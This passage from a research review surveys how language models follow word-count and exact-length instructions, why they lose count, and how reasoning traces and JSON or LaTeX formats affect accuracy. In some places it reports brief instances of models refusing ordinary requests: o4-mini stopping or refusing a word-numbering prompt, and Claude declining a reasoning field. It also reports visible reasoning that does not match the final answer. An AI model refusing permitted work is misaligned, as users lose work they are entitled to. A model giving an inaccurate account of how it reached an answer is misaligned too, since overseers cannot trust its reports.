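o4-mini's hits on longer texts suggest that stronger models can carry the loop further, or that they have another way of keeping track. OpenAI doesn't publish o4-mini's full traces, so outsiders can't tell which.

### Do models know how much they have written?

The model in the longest example misjudged the length of its draft by about 400 words. To find out how common such errors are, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to end its answer with the number of words it had actually written, not the number requested. They used lengths from 128 to 8,192 words and compared each reported count with the real one.

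Most models wrote too much when the requested length was short and too little when it was long. The word counts they reported for their answers were off in the same directions, but were consistently closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open-weight model, reported the requested number even when its answer was far from that length. Qwen3-1.7B did the same when it wrote a pair of poems totaling 247 words and reported 300. The most likely explanation is that these models mostly repeat the requested number, with some adjustment, and do little or no counting.

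o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported their lengths more accurately, and they also followed length instructions better than most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that poor awareness of length is one reason why models miss. But the link could arise without any awareness. A model that always reports the requested number will seem accurate whenever its answer happens to be the right length, so models that follow the instruction well will also seem to know how much they have written. A fairer test would use only the answers that missed, and ask whether the model reported the miss.

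Claude's reports were among the more accurate in length whether thinking was on or off, so it doesn't seem to need a separate reasoning trace to estimate how long they are.

A training experiment gives better evidence that awareness of length matters. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small open-weight models for writing to the requested length and also trained them to count the words in their own answers. On three length benchmarks, these models scored an average of 4.59 points higher than models trained with the strongest competing method, which used only rewards. Learning to count words seems to have helped the models write to length, though the extra gain was modest.

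### Models from 2026

Newer models still miss exact lengths, even very short ones, when they have little or no room to reason. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, three times each. They limited the output to 120 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace for a 16-word story would need at least about four times as many. The table shows six of the models' exact-match rates for the request "Answer using exactly N words".

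| Model | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.7% |

Across the 11 models with usable results, about half of the answers had the wrong length, but those answers were off by only 1.4 words on average. Allowing a small tolerance therefore makes a large difference. When asked for 8 to 12 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time and GPT-4o mini 97% of the time.

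The wording of the request also matters. When Zhan and colleagues changed it to "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the average rate for the 11 models fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 fell from 34.3% to 6.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell by only about three points. Differences between studies of exact length may therefore come partly from the wording of their requests.

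These results are a baseline for answering directly. The next step is to run the same requests with reasoning on, since these models should easily be able to number the words of a 12-word answer. There seems to be no public comparison of exact lengths with and without reasoning for the leading models of 2026.

Long texts remain difficult too. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, asked five models for more than 10,000 stories each, of "approximately N words", with an average target of 6,242. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, coming within 10% of the target in 38.4% of its stories, compared with only 9.6% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash's stories averaged 3,155 words, about half the requested length. GPT-5.4's typical story was off by 40%, although its average of 6,651 words was close to the average target because stories that were too long offset those that were too short. The study didn't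 compare reasoning settings, so it can't show whether more reasoning would have brought the stories closer to their targets.

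## Why do models lose count, and does writing the count down fix it?

Models lose count because they have no built-in counter that goes up with each word. Writing the count down helps greatly when the model can number each word as it writes, but usually doesn't help when it has to count a long row of identical items in the request.

### No units and no running total

Tokens don't match the units a user wants counted. "Strawberry" may reach the model as "straw" and "berry", so counting tokens would give the wrong number of words, and neither token shows how many r's it contains.

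The model also has nowhere to store a running total. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a recurrent network, an older design that updates a stored state with each item it reads. Such a network can keep a total in that state and add 1 for each item that counts. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, however long the text is. It can reuse partial results from earlier tokens, but each such step uses up a layer, so a chain of 300 additions doesn't fit into a model with 80 layers.

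From this, the tokenization study concludes that a transformer can't count texts of unlimited length if it has to answer immediately. That doesn't follow, because the study places these models in a class of circuits called TC0, and circuits in that class can count by adding many numbers in parallel.

A parallel method also has a weakness, because it can become less precise as the count grows. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over a starting token and the n items after it. The starting token then gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), and a later layer could work out n from that. Going from 10 items to 11 changes the weight from 0.0909 to 0.0833. Going from 300 to 301 changes it by only 0.00001, about 700 times less. A model that counted this way would easily distinguish 10 from 11 but would need very precise arithmetic to distinguish 300 from 301.

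Models can also learn a counter during training. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up the character lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the total as a position on a curve in its internal values. Attention heads then transform this curve to estimate how much room is left. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by changing the internal values, and they found character sequences that disrupt the count. So a model can track length without writing the count down. But this count restarts at every line break, and writing a 300-word letter requires a count that continues to the end.

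### What a written count adds

A reasoning trace can supply the missing total. Once the model has written "17", it can read that number at the next step and only has to add 1. Each step needs little computation, and the number of steps depends on the length of the trace, not on the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that, in theory, a transformer with unlimited room and no copying errors could carry out any computation this way.

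In practice, accurate counting also depends on whether the tokenizer keeps the items separate. The tokenization study tested this by having GPT-4o mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. The tokenizer merges neighbouring letters in a plain string, but other formats keep them apart. The table shows the percentage of correct counts when the model answered directly and when it wrote a running count. Each figure comes from 1,000 strings.

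| Format of the string | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, letters merged into tokens | 30.1 → 45.7 | 15.1 → 9.1 | 6.4 → 2.0 |
| Separated by spaces | 46.2 → 58.4 | 16.1 → 24.9 | 7.5 → 10.9 |
| Separated by commas | 56.0 → 55.4 | 19.4 → 38.6 | 10.2 → 28.1 |
| Each letter its own token | 50.7 → 96.8 | 15.8 → 81.6 | 7.9 → 56.1 |

Writing the count down made answers worse on plain strings of more than 20 letters. When each letter had its own token, it raised accuracy from 7.9% to 56.1% even on the longest strings. These accuracy figures are out of date. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B counted the characters in a string correctly 98% of the time without thinking. But how text is split into tokens matters for format rules, because many words are single tokens, which makes words easier to count than letters.

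Even models that reason struggle to count words in long texts. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models how often each word on a list occurred in a paragraph. They gave each model 20 tasks per setting and five attempts at each task, and by the usual convention one correct attempt is enough to pass. With six words on the list and at least 150 words in the paragraph, OpenAI's o1 passed 95% of the tasks and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, passed 30%. Other reasoning models did much worse than o1. DeepSeek-R1 passed 35%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed none, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 25%. When the text had at least 2,000 words and the list at least three, even o1 passed fewer than 40% of the tasks.

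### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far models can count on a very simple task. They showed a model a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The model had to reply with only an integer. They started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length, until the model was clearly wrong more often than right.

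*Counting capacity* is the length up to which the model usually returns the exact count. To find it, Dai and Fan try every possible cut in the record of right and wrong answers. Suppose the model is right at c₁ of the n₁ lengths up to the cut and at c₂ of the n₂ lengths beyond it. The estimated accuracies are p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂, and the fit of the cut is the log-likelihood

c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

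The capacity is the cut with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half, p₂ is below one half, and the fit is clearly better than that of a single accuracy for the whole record.

If a model is right at every length up to 50 except 31, and wrong from 51 to 80, a cut at 50 has a log-likelihood of about −5 and a cut at 30 about −33, so the capacity is 50 despite the mistake at 31. The method has to tolerate such mistakes because most first mistakes are isolated. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length.

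The 296 measurements cover 205 models, many of them tested with reasoning both on and off. The median capacity is 50 items and the highest is 627. Accuracy drops abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items rises by about one tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, is right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but at most 20% of the time at 345.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
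|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Newer models don't reliably count higher than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 620 items, but its successor, Opus 4.7, reaches only 158. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median amount of text a model can accept grew about eightfold.

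The limit also depends on how the items look. Claude Sonnet 5 counts up to 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps between two models mean little.

A model that loses count often also breaks the format rule. Of 45,287 replies, 8.6% were not a single integer, and most of these came from tasks beyond the model's counting limit. More than half of the non-integer replies reached the maximum output length without giving an answer. Another 1,401 contained step-by-step counting or an explanation, which the instructions had forbidden.

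### Does reasoning raise the limit?

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, using token counts to check that the off setting worked. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Despite that zero, some models changed a lot. For the middle half of the models, the change ranged from a loss of three items to a gain of seven. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. The largest gains were in DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning.

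Sixteen of the 77 reasoning models used up their 8,192 output tokens before they clearly lost count, so Dai and Fan retested them with four times the tokens. The median change across all 77 rose only from zero to one item. Ten of the sixteen still didn't reach a clear counting limit, so their true gain remains uncertain.

The traces help explain why reasoning so often fails here. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Sometimes the model stated a number first and then "verified" it. In many other traces, it wrote out a copy of the row and counted the copy instead. The copy ended at a round number in 125 cases and ran past the true end in 96. In one such trace, the model reached 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual row. In another 140 cases, the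 model kept recounting until it ran out of room.

Correct answers don't always come from the written count. One model gave the correct total of 198 items, well above its capacity of 132, after abandoning its written tally at 93. It wrote that it had no precise way to check and would settle on 198. The tally can't have produced that answer, though the visible text may not show everything, since some companies publish only a summary of the trace.

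### The count inside the model

A model's internal values can contain the right number, or something close to it, even when its answer is wrong. Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models using a *linear readout*, a weighted sum of internal values that they fitted to predict the count. Within a model's capacity, the rounded readout from an early layer matched the true count 69 to 96% of the time. By the last layer, that figure dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

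Beyond the capacity, the early readout still rose as the row got longer, though more slowly than before, while the last-layer readout fell. No layer gave the exact count any more, so the wrong answers weren't replacing a correct count from an earlier layer. The models kept a rough signal of how many items there were, but the later layers failed to turn it into the right number.

A readout can pick up information that the model never uses, so Dai and Fan also changed the internal values. Shifting the count signal at every item in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, which indicates that those three use the signal. The same change had no effect in the other three.

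Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar pattern in letter counting. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters in words, such as the p's in "apple", where the answer was always one, two or three. The models did little better than guessing. Yet a linear readout at the word's last token recovered the letter count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words that the model went on to get wrong.

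In Qwen2.5-3B, the errors came mainly from the last two layers, which pushed the answer towards "1" whatever the word. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had the same problem, though all the models tested were small, older ones that had to answer in a single token. The study therefore shows how a model can lose a count before it outputs an answer, but not how often this happens in current systems.

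### Words differ from identical items

Numbering words in a reasoning trace works better for a letter to a landlord than for a row of a's, because the words in a letter mostly differ. If a model numbers its draft "1 Dear, 2 Ms, 3 Patel, 4 the, 5 boiler", the 5 is attached to "boiler", so the model can find its place in the draft and continue with the next word. If it has written "12 a" while counting a row of a's, nothing in the text shows which "a" comes next. Finding the next one would require the number of a's already passed, which is what the model is trying to work out.

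Dai and Fan use this difference to explain their result. A model can keep a running value in its trace if it can tie each note to a recognizable place in the text. They tested three models on tasks with such places, including adding up a list of changes to a number and following a chain of words that each point to the next. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only 89 identical items, followed a chain of about 300 links and handled 320 additions without a mistake.

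Object tracking gives a closer comparison of models with reasoning on and off. The model reads a series of swaps between objects and works out where each object ends up. Reasoning improved performance in 12 of 13 models and raised the number of swaps they could handle by a median factor of 4.6, while their counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

The explanation fits these results, but a more direct test would compare rows of identical items with equally long rows of different words, with reasoning on and off. Different words help only if the model writes its count down. When the six open-weight models had to count one item scattered among others and answer immediately, they were right only 10 to 48% of the time, even though the counts were well within their capacity.

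The zero median gain is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a model write 300 words. Writing to length also differs from counting a given text, because a model can number each word as it writes and doesn't have to keep finding its place in a source text.

Limited counting capacity also doesn't explain most misses on short answers. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 hit an exact length of 5 to 12 words only 82.3% of the time, although it can count 133 items without reasoning. The model also has to compose a sentence that ends naturally at the required length, which being able to count doesn't ensure.

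### Numbering every word

Xie and Lee turned numbering into a prompt. It tells the model to write a marker before each word, starting at the requested length and going down by one each time, and to stop at zero. A five-word request to a landlord would look like this:

`<5>Please <4>repair <3>the <2>kitchen <1>boiler. <0>`

A program then removes the markers and leaves the sentence. The model reads the last marker, subtracts one and writes a word, so it doesn't have to track how many words it has written. The marker also shows how many words are left to finish the sentence.

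The table compares the countdown with the plain request on free text of 1 to 1,000 words.

| Model | Exact-match rate, plain request | Exact-match rate, countdown | Average deviation, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | under 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.6% | 83.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.6% | 80.9% | 64% |
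| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.6% | 49.7% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 1.8% | 31.5% | 1,351% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 41.6% | 51.2% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 rose from 1.9% to 94.2% because the numbers were written on the page. A better internal count can't explain the rise, since the model's counting capacity in Dai and Fan's test is 54, and only about one in twenty of the lengths from 1 to 1,000 is that short.

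For Qwen3-32B, thinking alone raises the exact-match rate only to 5.6%, while the countdown raises it to 83.1% with thinking off. Turning thinking on as well brings no further gain. The numbered text is itself the answer, so the model doesn't have to copy it from a reasoning trace, a step that can change a draft's length.

Writing the count down does not fully fix the problem. On LIFEBench, whose requests go up to 8,192 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 39.1% of the time with this method, compared with 4.5% with a plain request. Most of the remaining failures were one word short because the model had run a marker and a word together. In Chinese, where the markers count characters, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 53.7% of the time on free text.

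o4-mini reacts badly to the prompt. Its exact-match rate improves, but its average miss grows from 34 words to 347. From reading samples, Xie and Lee found that it sometimes refuses or stops after the first few markers. They suspect that the countdown looks to the model like a request to reveal its hidden reasoning, which its training guards against.

### What numbering does to the writing

Xie and Lee also tried the countdown on their 175 chatbot requests from the MT-Bench benchmark, and their paper gives conflicting exact-match rates for GPT-4.1. The rate is 96.3% in one passage and more than 95% in the abstract, but 74.9% in two tables and another passage. No table of results for these requests contains the higher figure, so 74.9% is the one to use. That is still a large improvement on the 9.7% GPT-4.1 achieved with the plain request.

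The writing got worse with this method, despite the abstract's statement that it preserves quality. With o4-mini as the judge, GPT-4.1's average score on MT-Bench's ten-point scale fell from 4.84 to 4.06, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 5.73 to 5.03. A plausible reason is that the model has to write a number before each word, which breaks up the sentence.

Writing a draft first seems to avoid this loss of quality. GPT-4.1 writes a free draft and then, in the same response, a numbered version based on it. Its exact-match rate was 66.9%, somewhat lower than with the countdown alone, but its quality score rose to 5.33, which was also higher than with the plain request.

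A single judge and 175 requests may not measure quality well enough to show exactly how much the countdown lowers it. Under the plain request, the judge rated GPT-4.1-mini above the larger GPT-4.1, and all three Qwen3 models scored higher with the countdown than without it.

### Numbering first and rewriting afterwards

The main prompt in *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) tells the model to number its words upwards in a planning section, one per line, and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. The researchers asked six models to summarize Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter at eight exact lengths from 20 to 5,000 words, with five attempts at each length. The table compares the average deviation from the requested length under this prompt and under the better of two plain prompts.

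| Model | Better plain prompt | Number, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% |

The numbering prompt did better than the plain prompts for three models and worse for three. Akinfaderin and colleagues report an improvement for four of the six because they also count a second prompt, which asks for an outline before the word count. That prompt narrowly beat the plain ones for Claude 3 Haiku, with a deviation of 12.0%. They don't report exact-match rates, so these figures can't be compared directly with the countdown's.

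For stories, the plain prompt did better in five of the six models. But the alternative prompt asked for an outline and controlled plot development, and it left out the numbered list of words. The result is evidence against planning a story's length this way and doesn't test numbering.

Two features of the method may explain why it seems to help less than the countdown. The model, not a program, turns the numbered list into prose, and it can add or drop words in the process. It may also skip the numbering. In a test on a seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, the planning prompts added only about 130 tokens per response, while the requested summaries averaged about 1,100 words. Numbering every word of a summary that long would take thousands of extra tokens, so the model probably numbered few of the words in its longer summaries.

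## How does reasoning interact with JSON and other machine-readable formats?

Asking a model for JSON often makes its answers to hard problems worse. A separate reasoning trace removes most of that loss in mathematics and science, but not in writing. Few researchers have tested whether a trace also makes the JSON valid more often.

Suppose a property manager's software accepts repair requests only in this form:

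`{"room": "kitchen", "problem": "boiler", "urgent": true}`

A *schema* lists the fields such an object must have and the type of value each can hold. Software rejects the output if the model leaves out the closing brace, because the JSON is invalid. But if the model writes "bathroom" when the boiler is in the kitchen, the output is still valid and the plumber goes to the wrong room. IFEval's JSON rule can catch only the first kind of mistake, and the second may now be more common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but even the best extracted only 83.0% of the values correctly from text.

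### Constrained decoding

Developers can enforce a format with *constrained decoding*, which blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required grammar. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write it as

p_GCD(x_t | x_<t, G) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is valid under G]

Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text so far, G is the grammar, and p is the model's ordinary probability. The last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. The sign ∝ means the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

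Suppose the model has written the repair request as far as `"urgent": ` and considers three continuations, each a single token.

| Next token | Ordinary probability | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| `"yes"` | 60% | 0% |
| `false` | 30% | 75% |
| `true` | 10% | 25% |

Without the grammar, the model will probably write "yes", which a person would understand but the software would reject. With the grammar, it will probably write `false`, which is valid but means the opposite. The grammar can guarantee valid syntax, but it contains no information about the boiler, so it can't guarantee that the value is right.

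Constrained decoding also checks only the next token. For example, a model might give one permitted opening, A, a probability of 90% and another, B, 10%. Without constraints, it would complete A validly 1% of the time and B every time, so about 92% of its valid outputs would start with B (0.1 out of 0.109). Constrained decoding still chooses A 90% of the time, then forces the model into a continuation it would hardly ever write. *Grammar-aligned decoding* methods correct this only approximately, because exact correction takes too much computation.

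In commercial products, even the guarantee of valid syntax has exceptions. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature in Claude, warns that an answer may not match the schema if Claude refuses the request or reaches its output limit. Claude may also change the capitalization of a value from a fixed list. The grammar can't enforce a minimum or maximum for a number or for the length of a text field, so the model must follow a 200-character limit without that enforcement, and the result must be checked afterwards.

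### Where the trace goes

If the grammar G applied from the first token, the model would have to start with a brace and could not write a trace. The usual solution is to enforce the grammar only on the answer. The model writes the trace c for a request q without constraint, then draws the answer r from p_GCD(r | q, c, G).

SGLang's *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models* describes how to exempt the reasoning trace from the grammar when running open-weight models. The developer specifies which marker ends the trace, and SGLang applies the grammar only after that marker appears. Anthropic likewise applies the grammar to Claude's direct output and not to its thinking.

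A model without a separate reasoning trace can reason inside the JSON object if the schema puts a free-text field before the answer. *Prove What You Can* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, used such fields throughout its schema. Only 34 of 4,085 responses (0.8%) needed a second request to correct the format, and accuracy was about the same as or slightly higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

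It is easy to put the answer before the reasoning by mistake. Claude writes required fields before optional ones, so if the answer field is required and the reasoning field is optional, the reasoning will come too late to improve the answer. Anthropic also warns that Claude may refuse to fill in a field that asks for its step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

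A reasoning trace can also use up the output limit before the model gives its answer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) tested models on environmental decisions, and tight output limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and used a second, schema-constrained request to extract the choice. With this change, at least 96% of each affected model's responses were usable.

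### Does thinking make valid output more likely?

There is very little direct evidence on how reasoning affects JSON output. In Senthil Kumar's comparison of thinking on and off, thinking had no stable effect on compliance with IFEval's JSON rule. Larger studies of output validity mostly don't compare the two modes.

Lee and colleagues report output validity only with thinking turned off. Six open-weight models produced valid output 55.7% of the time when the prompt asked for a format, and 92.2% of the time with constrained decoding. With prompting alone, three of the six managed only 36 to 40%, although the appendix describes the rate as high for most models. Even Qwen3-32B, at 76.4%, could have done much better or worse with reasoning.

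In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with only the prompt enforcing the schemas. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema, and retried a step if a program rejected the output. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 3.04 attempts to get through all three steps, close to the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96. Across all the models, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed.

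The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in a *Markdown fence*, the three backticks that mark a block of code. A program can remove the fence, but only 48.0% of the 681 fenced outputs were valid afterwards. Most of the rest had a text field that was too long. In another failure, a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, although the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter.

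These faults resemble violations of different groups of IFEval rules. Adding a code fence is a small local slip, like using a forbidden comma, while keeping a field within a length limit requires some counting. If the pattern in Qwen3 and Hunyuan carried over to JSON, thinking might produce more fences and fewer overlong fields, with little change in the overall validity rate. A useful experiment would therefore record each kind of fault separately, with thinking on and off.

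Model size and schema structure can also affect validity. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that some models with fewer than four billion parameters copied the schema back instead of filling it in. Their failure rate was 2 to 3% with flat schemas and 68 to 69% with schemas that used reusable definitions, a standard feature of JSON schemas.

A task often requires more than passing the schema. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B had to describe cause and effect as a graph. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that passed the schema from 74.5% to 97.2%. But among the outputs that passed, about the same share described a legitimate graph with constrained decoding (79.0%) as without it (81.1%).

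### The format tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate about content. It reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats reduced accuracy more. Many researchers blamed constrained decoding and tried to improve it. Lee and colleagues tested whether constrained decoding was the main cause.

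The study defines the *format tax* as performance in free text minus performance in a required format. A positive tax means the format made the answers worse. The study covers six open-weight and four commercial models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and the typesetting language LaTeX), and tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing. It counts a correct answer as correct even if its format is broken, so invalid formatting doesn't affect the result.

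The key comparison has models answer in free text, then with a prompt that requests a format, then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points across the six open-weight models, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the request alone.

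So better decoding could recover only a small part of the average loss, though it can matter a great deal in particular cases. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics when a grammar enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. It lost less than three points when it was asked for XML but no grammar enforced it.

Asking for a machine-readable format seems to make answers less accurate by shortening the visible reasoning. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-text one, and answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when the length differed most. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that models skip steps they would have written out in free text.

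Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average with the request alone, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tax is not inevitable with structured output, although four commercial models are too few to show how commonly models avoid it.

### How much thinking recovers

The next table shows how requiring a format changed the open-weight models' accuracy, in points, compared with free text in the same thinking mode. Each cell gives the change with thinking off, then with thinking on, averaged over the four formats, with and without constrained decoding.

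| Model | Science | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6 → −1 | −7 → 0 | −7 → +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 → +2 | −8 → +1 | −11 → +1 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | −2 → +2 | −5 → −2 | +3 → −1 |
| Olmo3-7B | −5 → +2 | −7 → 0 | −4 → −1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +3 → +3 | −10 → −3 | −6 → −1 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | −8 → +4 | −6 → 0 | +1 → +8 |

These figures average a loss of five points with thinking off and a gain of about one point with thinking on. With thinking on, the model can solve the problem in the trace before the format applies, so a short answer no longer limits how much working it can do. The models used the trace almost entirely to solve the problem. At most 3% of its sentences mentioned the format, which is one reason not to assume that thinking makes the output valid more often.

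Thinking can reduce the tax and still make formatted answers worse, because it also changes the free-text score. Olmo3-7B solved 69.3% of the logic puzzles in free text with thinking off, but only 51.7% with thinking on. In a required format, turning thinking on lowered its accuracy from about 65% to 51%, even though the tax almost disappeared. The study limited thinking to 8,192 tokens, so some traces may have been cut off. Overall, thinking significantly improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and made them significantly worse in 11, eight of which were on the logic puzzles.

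Lee and colleagues also tested *two-pass reformatting*. The first request doesn't mention a format, so the model answers in free text, and a second request asks it to convert that answer. With thinking off, this significantly improved scores in 42 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in only two. The average gain was 6.8 points, less than the 9.2 points from thinking, but reformatting carried less risk. It uses roughly twice as many tokens.

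### Writing in LaTeX

Thinking did not help in the same way on writing tasks. GPT-5.2 scored the quality of 500 pieces of writing from each model. The table shows how many points the quality score changed when the answer had to be in LaTeX, compared with free text in the same thinking mode.

| Model | One pass, thinking off | One pass, thinking on | Two passes, thinking off | Two passes, thinking on |
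|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −8.4 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −13.7 | −11.9 | −6.1 | −4.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −6.8 | −6.5 | −4.2 | −12.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.8 | −7.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

Thinking left the loss about the same in two models and increased it in the other two. A second pass recovered much of the loss for every model except SmolLM3-3B. That model recovered some with thinking off and did much worse with thinking on. Removing the LaTeX commands before scoring made little difference, so the judge was probably not just reacting to them.

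The contrast probably arises because a trace can contain the finished solution to a mathematics problem but usually contains only a plan for a writing task. In the mathematics problem, the model then only has to copy a number into the answer field. In the writing task, it still has to compose the text while handling the LaTeX. A first pass in free text produces the whole text before any formatting starts. The landlord letter is more like the writing task than the mathematics problem.

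### Is spare capacity the real issue?

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gives a different account of which models lose accuracy when they must follow a format. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, so a strong model can do both, while a model near its limit loses accuracy, whether its weights are open or closed.

The experiment used four commercial models. The JSON prompt specified a long schema with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Because this prompt is also longer and more demanding than "think step by step", Fan added a control that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows percentage accuracy on difficult competition mathematics for the three models with results in all three conditions.

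| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The prose control shows that a more demanding prompt explains only part of the loss for the two weaker models. On easy school mathematics, JSON changed each model's accuracy by at most four points.

Haiku's loss came mostly from the output limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers were cut off, and raising the limit to 8,192 reduced the loss from 36.2 points to 4.7. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for the capacity account, because none of its answers reached the limit and raising the limit hardly helped.

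The evidence from Sonnet is weaker than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its results with simpler prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the service behind the model, but if those scores are right, even the strongest of the four models can lose accuracy with a long schema. "Capacity" is also hard to measure independently. Haiku and Sonnet are almost equally accurate without JSON, so Fan infers Sonnet's spare capacity partly from its shorter solutions, which had a median of 94 tokens, compared with 665 for Haiku.

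The two studies seem to disagree about Haiku 4.5, which loses nothing in one and 36 points in the other. Besides the output limit, differences between the schemas explain much of this gap. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. When Fan tried a similarly light schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning in that batch. It scored 86.0% with a medium schema and 55.3% with the long one. GPT-4o mini's score also fell across the three schemas, from 58.3% to 47.1% to 36.3%.

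Both studies also found that separating reasoning from formatting helps. When Fan told the models to reason in free text and then write JSON in the same response, Haiku recovered about 80% of its losses and GPT-4o mini about 87%. The only test of a built-in thinking mode was small, with 133 competition problems. When answering in JSON, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer problems with standard settings and three fewer with extended thinking. Neither difference was statistically significant.

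### Formats that leave no room to reason

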